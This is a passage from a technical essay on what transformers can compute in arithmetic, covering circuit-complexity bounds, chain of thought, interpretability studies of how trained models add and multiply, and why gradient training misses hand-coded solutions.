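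These codes also change with $k$, because more addends need larger groups of columns. The theorem is thus about a family of networks, and a family needs a *uniformity* condition, one rule that generates the weights for every length. A common condition, *L-uniformity*, requires one program to print the weights for length $N$ and another to print the code for each position, both using memory proportional to $\log N$. That is enough for a few counters that run up to $N$. Listing the AND terms of carry lookahead, for example, takes little more than loops over $i$ and $j$.

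L-uniformity rules out position codes that smuggle in answers to unsolvable problems, but it still allows them to do a lot. Svete and colleagues prove that transformers can run every L-uniform TC0 circuit, and they do it by writing the circuit's wiring into the position codes. If a token holds an input to a gate at position $m$, its code is approximately

$$\Bigl(\sqrt{1/m},\; \sqrt{1-1/m}\Bigr)$$

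which tells attention where that gate is. The transformer in this proof is a general machine for evaluating circuits, and the algorithm is in the codes. For constant-precision networks that repeat their layers, the codes also have to supply quotients and remainders of position numbers, which the networks can't compute for themselves.

A stricter result does not use codes tailored to each input length. With averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision, a single set of weights can work for all lengths and still reach a version of TC0 whose circuits follow an even simpler wiring rule. This restriction excludes little arithmetic, because column addition and long multiplication have very regular wiring.

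### Room to compute: filler tokens and depth

Both results about reaching TC0 give the transformer *padding*, filler tokens appended to the input as extra workspace. One attention layer compares about $N^2$ pairs of tokens, whereas a TC0 circuit may have $N^3$ or $N^{10}$ gates. With polynomially many filler tokens, L-uniform transformers of fixed depth exactly match L-uniform AC0 at constant precision and L-uniform TC0 at logarithmic precision. Raising the precision from logarithmic to polynomial adds no expressive power. These equivalences hold for both softmax and averaging hard attention. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers without padding cannot express all of either class, but have not proved it.

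Width hardly matters in these results, as long as each position has at least about $\log N$ bits in total, which it needs to store its own index. Those bits can be in one entry or spread over many, but the transformer can count only if they are in one entry. At constant precision, even a transformer with polynomial width can't compute functions outside AC0.

For multiplication, this means filler tokens can replace the width of order $n^2$ in Feng and colleagues' theorem. The natural layout uses one filler token per product of two digits, or 10,000 tokens for two hundred-digit factors, and each token's vector has a fixed number of entries.

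Depth adds power. A network that repeats its layers about $\log N$ times is best compared with circuits of logarithmic depth, and it can solve problems such as whether two points in a graph are connected. Sums and products don't need this extra depth, since constant-depth threshold circuits (TC0) can already compute them. Svete and colleagues suggest that a designer with a limited number of sequential steps should raise precision only to the logarithmic level and use the remaining steps for depth.

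### What chain of thought adds

A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate tokens that the model writes before its answer and can read back. The network runs once for each token, so the number of sequential steps is no longer fixed. To add a thousand numbers, a model can write the running total after each one. Each step then adds only two numbers, which a model with constant precision can do if it has enough width.

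What a decoder can compute depends on how many intermediate tokens it generates. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, softmax decoders that generate a number of intermediate tokens proportional to $\log n$ are still limited to AC0 at constant precision and TC0 at logarithmic precision. With polynomially many, decoders with averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

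A model can use the digits it has already printed to compute later ones, so the order of printing could matter. Feng and colleagues' impossibility proofs concern the first digit printed, which is the highest. Starting from the units wouldn't help with adding a list of numbers. The sum of a thousand bits and 499 has at most four digits, and the number of digits grows like $\log k$ for $k$ bits, which allows too few intermediate steps to take the computation outside AC0. This argument doesn't apply to multiplication, because the product of two $n$-digit numbers has about $2n$ digits.

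Whether polynomially long chains add power over none depends on whether TC0 is smaller than P, which nobody had proved when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote their survey in August 2026. If the two were equal, a transformer of fixed depth with enough filler tokens could solve every problem in P without writing out intermediate steps. The results on low precision are unconditional, because AC0 is provably smaller than TC0.

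AI systems proved several famous results in complexity theory that autumn. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, lists OpenAI's proof that randomness doesn't enlarge the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory. That class contains TC0, but the proof doesn't separate the two. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. The question of TC0 and P therefore still appears to be open, and P versus NP certainly is. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026), Fortnow notes that proving P ≠ NP would include showing that every possible set of neural-network weights fails on some problem.

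### Turing machines, with and without high precision

With no limit on the chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer with unlimited memory. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic gave a well-known proof in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021). Kolaitis and Sengupta list it among the results that assume averaging hard attention, arbitrary precision and an unlimited number of intermediate tokens, none of which any actual model has.

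Such proofs typically work like Percepta's interpreter. The tokens record the machine's steps, and attention uses this record to reconstruct the current location on the tape and the last symbol written there. Both reconstructions involve numbers that grow with the length of the run, so the precision has to grow too.

A 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues uses softmax and one fixed set of weights, but the context it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps the machine takes. If the length doubles with every step, simulating 100 steps takes about $10^{30}$ tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the proof's precision as logarithmic, while Brösamle and Eckstein's *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* describes it as linear. The two descriptions agree because the first is relative to the context length and the second to the number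 of steps, which is proportional to the logarithm of the context length.

Brösamle and Eckstein keep precision low and let the network grow with the context length instead. In the hard-attention version of their construction, nearly every number the network computes is −1, 0 or 1. Position codes are binary, with one bit per entry, so a context of a million tokens needs 20 entries. The network finds the last symbol written at a location by binary search, using one layer per bit of the position. Quadratic keys could do this lookup in a single layer, but they store $j^2$, which stops being exact beyond position 4,096 in single precision and beyond position 16 in bfloat16.

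Attention scores in this design are whole numbers before division by $\sqrt d$, so the gap between the best and second-best scores doesn't shrink at later positions. A moderate scaling factor is therefore enough to make softmax behave like hard attention. Rounding still causes small errors. For example, three tied positions should each get a weight of 1/3, which bfloat16 stores as about 0.334, so three values of 1 average to 1.002. After each attention layer, a feed-forward layer moves any entry within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to exactly that value. This works because there are only three values to restore. If entries could be any whole number up to the context length, the feed-forward layer would have to grow in proportion to that length.

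The cleanup doubles the number of layers, so the binary search alone takes 40 layers for a million tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. Both depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest run to simulate, so a given network can simulate runs only up to a fixed length. The proof also leaves out layer normalization, although Brösamle and Eckstein say it could be accommodated.

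### Does the theory predict training?

The older constructions have fixed depth and growing precision, which suggests that higher numerical precision would help a model that fails on long chains of thought. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction suggests adding layers instead. To compare the two remedies, they trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search algorithm that tries a digit and backtracks when it gets stuck.

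A six-layer model learned the search for chains of up to 8,192 tokens. When it was trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens, its accuracy dropped well before that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, but switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit activations made almost no difference.

This favors the low-precision theory, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one task, and a larger model often does better for reasons unrelated to these proofs. The constructions show only that logarithmic depth is enough, and Brösamle and Eckstein leave open whether it is necessary. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens increases the bits for each position from 13 to 14, which would call for about 8% more depth, but Brösamle and Eckstein added a third. Longer training also helped the six-layer model somewhat, so its size wasn't the only problem. They add that expressivity doesn't guarantee learnability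 even under their more realistic assumptions.

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that 32-bit models did better. The tasks differ, since Sudoku requires no large totals, and the training may differ too. Brösamle and Eckstein used mixed precision, which normally keeps the weights in 32 bits and does most of the calculations in 16. If Feng and colleagues used bfloat16 for the weights as well as the calculations, rounding would have erased many small updates during training, which would explain part of the gap.

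Brösamle and Eckstein also tested models that periodically write a summary of the search and continue from the summary alone. In theory, the size of such a model needs to grow only with the logarithm of the memory an algorithm uses, not of its running time. A 12-layer model trained on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each take one to nine million tokens. A Sudoku search needs the same amount of memory however long it runs, so the model never had to handle a longer context than it had seen in training.

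## Do trained transformers do arithmetic the way the hand-built ones do?

Some small trained transformers do. Researchers have examined the weights of these models and found that they represent numbers as points on circles and compute carries, as the hand-built networks do. Large language models use similar mechanisms, but researchers disagree about whether those mechanisms together form an algorithm.

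To reverse engineer a network, researchers usually start with a guess based on its weights and internal vectors, then test the guess by interfering with the network. In an *ablation*, they remove a component, or replace its output with an average, and see which answers go wrong. In *activation patching*, they copy a component's output from one run into another. For example, 47 + 85 carries a 1 out of the units column, but 42 + 85 doesn't. If a head transmits that carry, copying its output from the first run into the second should change the answer from 127 to 137.

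### Circles in small networks

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the possible pairs, and it also learned to add the remaining pairs. It relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five together give the right answer a margin of 2.41 over the closest wrong answer, compared with 0.0015 for any one alone.

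A weighted sum of the five clock scores accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. The network computes these scores from ten directions in its hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing them made the network worse than random guessing. The hidden units are also organized much as in Gromov's formula, since 433 of the 512 approximately compute a quadratic function of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

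A small change in architecture can produce a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with all attention weights fixed at the same value. Both learned to add perfectly and arranged their tokens in circles. But fixed attention weights can't supply the products that the clock algorithm needs, so the second network learned the pizza algorithm.

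Output scores distinguish the two algorithms because only the pizza algorithm's scores depend on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained only 75%. Varying the proportions of fixed and learned attention moved networks from one algorithm to the other.

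Many networks used neither. Among the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% had circular token vectors by a strict criterion, and among those with two to four layers, only 6–12% did. The rest arranged their tokens along lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for future work. These percentages don't describe ordinary transformers, because most of the networks had partly fixed attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different circuits all implement one abstract algorithm, so the number of algorithms depends partly on how finely one distinguishes them.

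### Carries in small adders

The one-layer transformer in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* adds five-digit numbers and prints the highest digit first. Three heads gather what it needs for the thousands digit:

- One head adds the two thousands digits and keeps the last digit of the result.
- Another determines whether the hundreds column sums to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
- The remaining head determines whether the tens column sums to 10 or more.

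That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward layer has memorized the right digit for each one, much like Leviathan's lookup table, but they haven't shown this experimentally.

This method looks only two columns back, so it should fail when a carry has to pass through two columns that both sum to 9. In 00445 + 00555, for example, the thousands digit depends on a carry from the units column. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed it, which is good evidence for their account. The network had learned the same shortcut that Liu's three-column adder uses. Just over 1% of random five-digit sums involve such a carry, which fits the 99% accuracy that *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports for this model.

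For that follow-up study, they trained 46 models, nearly all with two or more layers, and added many long carry chains to the training data. Sixteen models learned addition, seven learned subtraction and 23 learned both. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions, on tasks of up to 13 digits.

These models also print the highest digit first, so they must work out the carries before printing anything. According to Quirke and colleagues, they use a form of carry lookahead, labelling each column 1 if it generates a carry, U (uncertain) if it carries only when it receives a carry, and 0 otherwise. In 555 + 448, the labels from left to right are U, U and 1, so the carry from the units column passes through the other two and the answer is 1003.

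An automated search found all the required parts, in a workable order, in all 27 of the accurate models that could add. The models differed in which heads did which job and in how many backups they had. But the search looked for the parts that this algorithm prescribes, so finding them is only moderate evidence that the models use it. The causal tests are stronger, though Quirke and colleagues ran the full set on only four models:

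- *Patching.* Replacing activations so that only the deciding carry changed flipped exactly the affected digit. Replacements that left the carry the same had no such effect.
- *Interpolation.* When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the output jumped from one digit to the next, as it would with a pair of steep hinges.

Researchers separately tested whether the components they had identified in a five-digit model were enough to do the arithmetic. The model has 152 components, counting each head and feed-forward layer separately at each token position. Keeping the 48 identified components and replacing the rest with their average outputs preserved 94% of the model's accuracy, while keeping 48 random components preserved none.

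In the three-layer lookahead adder described earlier, a head attends directly to the nearest column that doesn't sum to 9. It is still unclear whether trained transformers do the same. Quirke and colleagues show that the resolved carry reaches the answer and determines it, but they don't show that any single head selects the deciding column.

### Numbers in large language models

These small models learned only arithmetic, with one digit per token, whereas language models learn it from ordinary text, usually with several digits per token. In Llama 3.1, for example, 47 and 85 are each a single token, so there are no separate digit columns to line up when adding them.

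Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. They found that all three represent a number $a$ approximately as a linear function of

$$\Bigl(a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\Bigr), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

with one cosine and one sine for each period $T$. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this a *generalized helix*.

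These periods complement each other. A circle of period 10 alone separates neighboring last digits by only 0.19, but the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 together, with equal weights, put the right last digit at least 2.5 ahead of any other. The circle of period 100 then only has to distinguish numbers that are ten apart, such as 32 and 42, and the line separates 32 from 132.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the internal vector for $a$ with its best helix approximation. Patching in the approximation had 86% as much effect on the correct answer's score as patching in the real vector, compared with 37% for a polynomial with a similar number of terms. They traced the calculation through three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14–18 build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19–27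 turn it into scores for the answer tokens. They conclude that language models add with the clock algorithm.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In Llama3-8B, they found that about 200 hidden units per layer in the second half of the network were enough for arithmetic. Most of these units follow simple rules. For 226 − 68 = 158, one active unit responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules depend on whether a number is even, or on its remainder after division. Each rule favors many answers, and the right answer scores highest because it satisfies the most rules. They call this a *bag of heuristics*.

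They assigned 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule. Disabling all the units of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type of rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. They also tested two explanations for the model's mistakes. On problems the model got wrong, the rules gave the right answer slightly less support, but no fewer rules applied.

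In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. Quirke and colleagues summarize the method as a hybrid of lookup tables and magnitude estimates. One path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path finds its exact last digit. For 47 + 85, an estimate of about 130 and a last digit of 2 identify 132. The estimate can be off by as much as four and still give the right answer, and the model doesn't need a carry.

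### Clock or bag of rules?

These accounts agree more than their names suggest. A hidden unit whose input varies with $a+b$ at period 10 can respond only to sums that end in a particular digit, such as 3, and Nikankin and colleagues would count this response as a rule. A unit whose input varies along the helix's line can respond to a range of results. The line could similarly supply Haiku's estimate, and the circles with shorter periods could supply the last digit.

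Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an ordered procedure that builds a representation of the sum and then reads it out, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe rules that contribute independently, in no particular order. The helix is well supported as a representation of numbers. The clock algorithm is less certain, because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. That step would distinguish the clock from the pizza algorithm, which also uses circles. The helix for $a+b$ also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

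*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B reusing one base-10 addition mechanism for both months and weekdays, rather than a separate circle of 12 for months and of 7 for weekdays. The mechanism uses circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. This reuse is some evidence for a shared mechanism because narrow rules for particular sums can't easily explain it, although the mechanism still consists of several parallel calculations.

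Language models can represent carries too. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines sums of several numbers and finds that a model's internal vectors cluster by the digit it is about to output. Within each cluster, the vectors separate by the incoming carry.

Training data may explain why the small adders have clearer carry circuits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), which finds explicit carries in a small multiplication model, suggests that large models' training data never forced them to carry systematically. Tokenization may also matter: Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with one token per digit might work differently. GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku all date from 2024 or earlier, so these studies don't show how the strongest current models add.

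### From trained weights back to a program

The studies above each took a lot of manual analysis. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automate much of it in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* by reversing the idea behind Tracr. They start from a trained transformer and look for a short program in D-RASP, a variant of RASP that uses softmax.

They first prove that a GPT-2-style transformer can be rewritten exactly as a D-RASP program if layer normalization can be replaced with a linear function. The program has a separate variable for every path through the network, so a network with four layers and four heads per layer becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every line that has little effect on the output and replaces learned matrices with simple operations where possible. For the task of finding the most frequent character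 in a string, this left three lines: average the tokens, use the averages as scores and pick the highest.

Another program copies a sequence in which no token repeats, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. Its first step records the previous token at each position, as the hand-set copying head does. After printing 23, the network finds the position whose recorded previous token is 23 and prints the token there, which is 6.

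Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same output as the network on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 tokens:

| | Tasks | Models that handled longer inputs | Successful decompilations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The successful algorithmic tasks included sorting, counting and finding the majority bit. The three failures were parity, copying strings with repeated symbols, and binary addition, the only task that involved adding numbers. The addition model got 50% of answers right even at the lengths it had trained on, and none on inputs of more than 100 tokens. It hadn't learned to add, so there was no addition algorithm to extract. The study therefore shows that trained transformers can contain short programs, but gives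 little evidence about how they do arithmetic.

Huang and colleagues also tried to decompile six models that were nearly perfect at their training lengths but failed on longer inputs. Decompilation worked for three of them when the program only had to match the network at the training lengths, but failed for the other three even then. A network can therefore give the right answers without containing a short program that this method can find.

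### What a construction adds to this research

A construction gives researchers a precise hypothesis to test. Zhong and colleagues could tell whether a network used the clock or the pizza algorithm because each can be written as a formula for the output scores. But a construction alone is not evidence about any particular trained model, and a model that doesn't match a known construction may use an algorithm nobody has written down yet.

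Constructions are also useful for testing interpretability tools, because their true algorithm is known. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) generates random RASP programs, compiles them with Tracr and trains another network to recover each program from the compiled weights. The result can be compared with the original program, which an ordinary trained network doesn't have.

Success on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones, though. Quirke and colleagues first mapped their models by disabling components one at a time. In a model that both adds and subtracts, this missed about ten components that matter for subtraction, because each had backups. Tests on compiled networks would not reveal this flaw if the compiler builds each part only once. Compiled weights are also distributed differently from trained ones, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations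 Across Neural Networks* (2026) converts Tracr's networks into transformers with weights distributed like those of trained models.

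## Why does training often miss a solution that exists?

By April 2026, the smallest hand-coded ten-digit adder in the AdderBoard contest had 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one had 62. Papailiopoulos says the gap exists because hand-coded models "don't need to be discoverable by SGD". That is surely right, but it doesn't explain what makes a solution hard to discover.

### The gap on ten-digit addition

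Several people who shrank the first trained entries found that accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters. They trained accurate models below that size by giving the optimizer fewer values to set freely. They replaced weight matrices with products of thinner ones, used one matrix for several jobs, and generated the digit vectors from a formula. One-layer models also trained better than two-layer models of the same size.

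*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reached 57 parameters in March 2026, although the April list still had a 67-parameter version. The model has one layer, one head, five entries per vector and two hidden units. It trained in about five minutes and solved all 10,010 test problems. The architecture places the ten digits at equal steps on a circle, and training set the radius, the starting angle and the step. The trained digits span an arc of only 69°. A short arc is nearly a parabola, so the result is close to the nearest-digit readout that people write by hand.

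Long carry chains are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev added extra problems that contain them. At first the program removed these problems whenever accuracy passed 90%. Accuracy then fell, the program added the problems back, and some runs repeated this cycle without converging. The new curriculum starts with many more carry problems and phases them out on a fixed schedule.

Zarechnev reports that this raised the share of successful random seeds from about 10% to 100%. The claim is based on roughly one success in ten seeds for a 75-parameter model and three in three for a 74-parameter model. At a success rate of 10%, three successes in a row would happen once in a thousand tries, so the new curriculum almost certainly helped. But three successes would not be very surprising even if the true rate were 50%, and neither figure is for the 57-parameter model.

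Zarechnev estimates that learning takes 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-coding, based on a 40-parameter hand-coded adder. The factor is 5.7 when compared with the 10-parameter entry and 11.4 with the later five-parameter adder. None of these ratios isolates the effect of training, because the networks differ in width, position codes and normalization. Two of the hand-coded entries also need 64-bit arithmetic. *MicroAdder*'s position code uses a fixed amplitude of 3.5 and slope of 0.15, which don't count as parameters, although an earlier version had learned values of 3.56 and 0.17. A cleaner experiment would train the exact architecture of the 10-parameter adder from random weights.

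### Flat gradients and narrow targets

Training adjusts each weight according to its *gradient*, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. Many hand-set weights lie where the gradient is almost zero.

Hard attention is an example. If a position has attention weight $\alpha$, its derivative with respect to the position's own score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The copying head in the toy decoder has a score gap of 20, so this derivative is about two billionths. A head that attends just as firmly to the wrong position has an equally small derivative, so training can barely correct it. With Leviathan's scaling factor of a million, the derivative is zero even in 64-bit arithmetic.

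Large score gaps also take many steps to learn. The stray attention shrinks like $e^{-\gamma}$ as the gap $\gamma$ widens, and so does the gradient that widens the gap. Under plain gradient descent, the gap therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Reaching the gap of 27 needed for place values up to a billion would take about two billion times as many steps as reaching 5.5, which is enough to read one bit among 32 positions. Optimizers that rescale small gradients, such as Adam, need considerably fewer steps.

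A ReLU unit gets no gradient if its threshold is above every sum it receives, because it then outputs zero for all examples and small changes to the threshold make no difference. Liu lists such "dead" units as one reason his trained adder has 181 parameters when about ten should be enough. The other reason is that weights in the ratio 1 : 0.1 : 0.01 are hard to learn, though his network eventually learned something close to them.

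Training also misses some solutions because they only work with very precise weights. Litzenberger's adder needs a slope too precise to store in 32 bits, so training at that precision couldn't reach it, whereas the five-parameter adder works across a wide range of attention sharpness. How hard a solution is to find therefore depends on the design as well as the task.

### Parity

Parity is the best-known function that transformers can compute but rarely learn. Chiang and Cholak's construction averages the bits, finds the position whose number equals the count of ones, and tests whether that position is even or odd.

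Suppose a network computes the average of 1,000 bits and multiplies it by a weight that should be exactly 1,000. If that weight is off by 0.1%, a count of 500 becomes 500.5, halfway between an even and an odd number. The same error would rarely change the output of a network that computes the majority from that average, because it matters only when the count is very close to half.

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved a general version of this in 2024. If a transformer's output is sensitive to every input bit, small changes to its weights raise the error steeply, and more steeply for longer inputs. Weights that compute parity therefore lie in sharp minima, which training is unlikely to reach from a random start.

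Learning to read only some of the bits also doesn't reduce the error on parity. Someone who sees 999 of 1,000 random bits can still only guess the answer, so a network that has learned to read all but one of the bits has the same error as one that has learned nothing. Writing out the running parity removes this obstacle, since each step then depends on only two bits.

### Which digits come first

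Ordinary addition has a similar problem in its lower columns. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 10.6 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. Making them print the units first, as people do on paper, didn't change this order and slowed learning overall.

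The statistics of the data can explain why training misses a solution. When four numbers are added, the units digit of one addend carries no information about the units digit of the sum, because the other three addends shift it at random. Only all four units digits together determine it. By contrast, the hundreds digit of an addend helps predict the thousands digit of the sum, since larger addends make larger totals.

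Each digit the model learns helps it predict the next. Suppose the model can tell from the higher digits that the tens column produces no carry. If one addend has a 7 in that column, the sum's tens digit must be 7, 8 or 9. Zhao and colleagues prove that, once the carry out of a column is known, each addend's digit in that column gives some information about the sum's digit there.

They tested this account by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. After hundreds of thousands of steps, the error rate for most of the lower digits was still close to the 90% expected from guessing. Noisy labels could have caused this, so they also trained a model on correct answers but ignored its errors on the thousands digit. The error rate for the lower digits stayed near 90% there too. This is good evidence that learning the high digits helps the model learn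 the lower ones. It also means that training starts with the high digits, while someone setting weights by hand, column by column, starts with the low ones.

Models with up to 100 million parameters still learned the digits in this unusual order, as did a pretrained model with one billion. Models can learn every digit this way, but the order becomes a problem when a step in the sequence is missing.

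### The middle digits of a product

Multiplication has easy steps at both ends of the answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply a long number by a single digit, the models learned the units digit early while also learning the others from the highest down.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer on 80,800 examples of multiplying two four-digit numbers. It learned the product's two lowest digits and its highest one, then the third-lowest, but never learned the other four. It got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the products.

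Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products of single digits. The three lowest digits of the answer depend on only 1, 3 and 6 of these products, while the four digits that the model missed depend on 10, 13, 15 and 16. The highest digit also depends on all 16, but the leading digits of the two factors usually determine it.

The model also got only about 1% of its *training* examples right, so it had failed to fit the data in the first place. A model with 12 layers did no better. Two changes to the training fixed the problem:

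- *Implicit chain of thought.* The training data at first contain the working. For 12 × 34, this is 48 + 360 and the running sum 408. After each pass through the data, the program deletes eight more of these tokens, until only the question and the answer are left. The final model got 100% right.
- *An extra error term.* While printing each digit, the model also has to predict that column's total including the incoming carry, from the output of two attention heads. For 12 × 34, the targets are 8, 10 and 4. This model got 99% right without ever seeing any working.

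This comparison is much fairer than the one between trained and hand-coded adders because the successful models have the same two-layer, four-head architecture as the one that failed, and the extra term is used only during training. The failed model's architecture could therefore represent multiplication.

Bai and colleagues examined the model trained with implicit chain of thought. Its first-layer heads each attend to a pair of digits and store the result at an earlier token. Its second-layer heads then collect the pairs that belong to the current column. The model represents digits with the same kind of circles found in other trained adders. The model that failed shows neither the circles nor the necessary connections between distant digits.

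Some researchers conclude that gradient descent has trouble learning long-range dependencies. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) objects that multiplication has no such dependencies if the input has the right layout. Wei writes all the products of two binary digits into a grid and lets a small network with 321 parameters update each cell from its neighbors. This network learned to multiply perfectly. Transformers trained on the same grid predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them.

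The layout, though, supplies much of the solution. The grid already contains every digit product, each cell comes with a number that indicates whether its value is odd or even, and the training data consist of single steps of the known algorithm. Wei is right that the difficulty depends on the format, but a transformer that receives only the digits in a row still faces it. In practice the two papers agree, since training worked in both once someone supplied the intermediate quantities.

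### A random network that adds

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found that circuits for addition are not extremely rare, despite the difficulties described so far. They gave a two-layer transformer random weights, froze its attention and feed-forward layers, and trained only the token vectors, the position vectors and the output matrix. For ten-digit addition, they trained about 104,000 parameters and froze about 25 million.

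| | 1,024 entries per vector | 16 entries per vector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Embeddings and output matrix trained | 100% | 26.6% |
| Everything trained | 100% | 67.5% |

The lowest score is probably close to guessing if it counts individual output tokens instead of whole sums. Training only the output matrix gave 27.3%, but training only the token and position vectors gave 100%, so the random layers could already add when given suitable input vectors.

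Zhong and Andreas explain this with a construction in their appendix, which shows that addition needs only a few entries per vector. To find the digit for a column, take each number's digits up to that column and put a decimal point after the column's own digit. Add the two numbers and subtract the digits already printed. In the hundreds column of 478 + 256 = 734, this gives

$$4.78 + 2.56 - 0.34 = 7$$

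The tens column gives 7.8 + 5.6 − 0.4 = 13, so the network prints 3.

The place values come from ordinary softmax attention. One head gives the digit in column $j$ the score $\varepsilon \cdot 10^{\,j-i}$ when it reads from column $i$. For tiny scores, $e^s \approx 1 + s$, so the head's output is a plain average plus a small place-value sum. A second head computes the plain average, and subtracting it leaves the place-value sum. The next layer brings the sums for both numbers to the output position, and ReLU spikes convert the total into a digit.

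The random network almost certainly doesn't use this exact method, because the units digit would affect the tenth column with a relative weight of $\varepsilon \cdot 10^{-9}$, which 32-bit rounding would wipe out. The construction shows only that addition needs little working space. A random network with 1,024 entries per vector has many directions, and training can find a few in which the frozen layers happen to do something useful.

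Zhong and Andreas also found that these networks imitate another random transformer well only if that transformer is narrow. Error rises sharply as its width grows from 12 to 32 entries. Tasks that need more working space therefore seem to need trained layers.

Width also helps full training. The fully trained network with 16 entries scored 67.5%, although *MicroAdder* adds perfectly with five. The two differ in position codes and curriculum, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that narrow networks need a much more careful training recipe.

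### From constructions to learning guarantees

A construction can yield a bound on how many examples a learner needs. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) derives such bounds for C-RASP, a variant of RASP whose programs count positions and compare the counts. The learner in the paper draws all its weights at random, instead of using gradient descent, and redraws them until it gets every training example right.

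If each weight can take $Q$ values and the construction constrains $M$ of them, a random draw contains the construction with a probability of at least $Q^{-M}$. The number of examples needed for an error rate below $\varepsilon$ is then roughly

$$N \approx \frac{M \ln Q}{\varepsilon}$$

In a network with $L$ layers of width $d$, $M$ grows as $Ld$, while the number of weights grows as $Ld^2$. Most of the weights can take any value, as long as a few blocks of zeros keep them from interfering.

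Their example is a program with seven operations and nine variables that checks whether parentheses balance. Take a network with seven layers of width 64 and 8-bit weights, and suppose the construction needs a width of 20. Then $M$ is about 48,500, and an error rate of 1% requires about 27 million examples. That is a lot of examples for such a simple task, but only the number of random draws, up to about $10^{117{,}000}$, is absurd.

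The bound limits the data a learner needs but not the computation. The two-layer multiplier failed at optimization, since it couldn't fit even its training examples. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues rely on earlier work suggesting that trained networks generalize because good solutions occupy a large volume of weight space. They haven't yet tested their bounds in experiments.

E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), the learner instead observes an expert program doing arithmetic on a grid. At each step, it observes which symbol the program reads, what the program writes and where it moves, but not the program's internal state.

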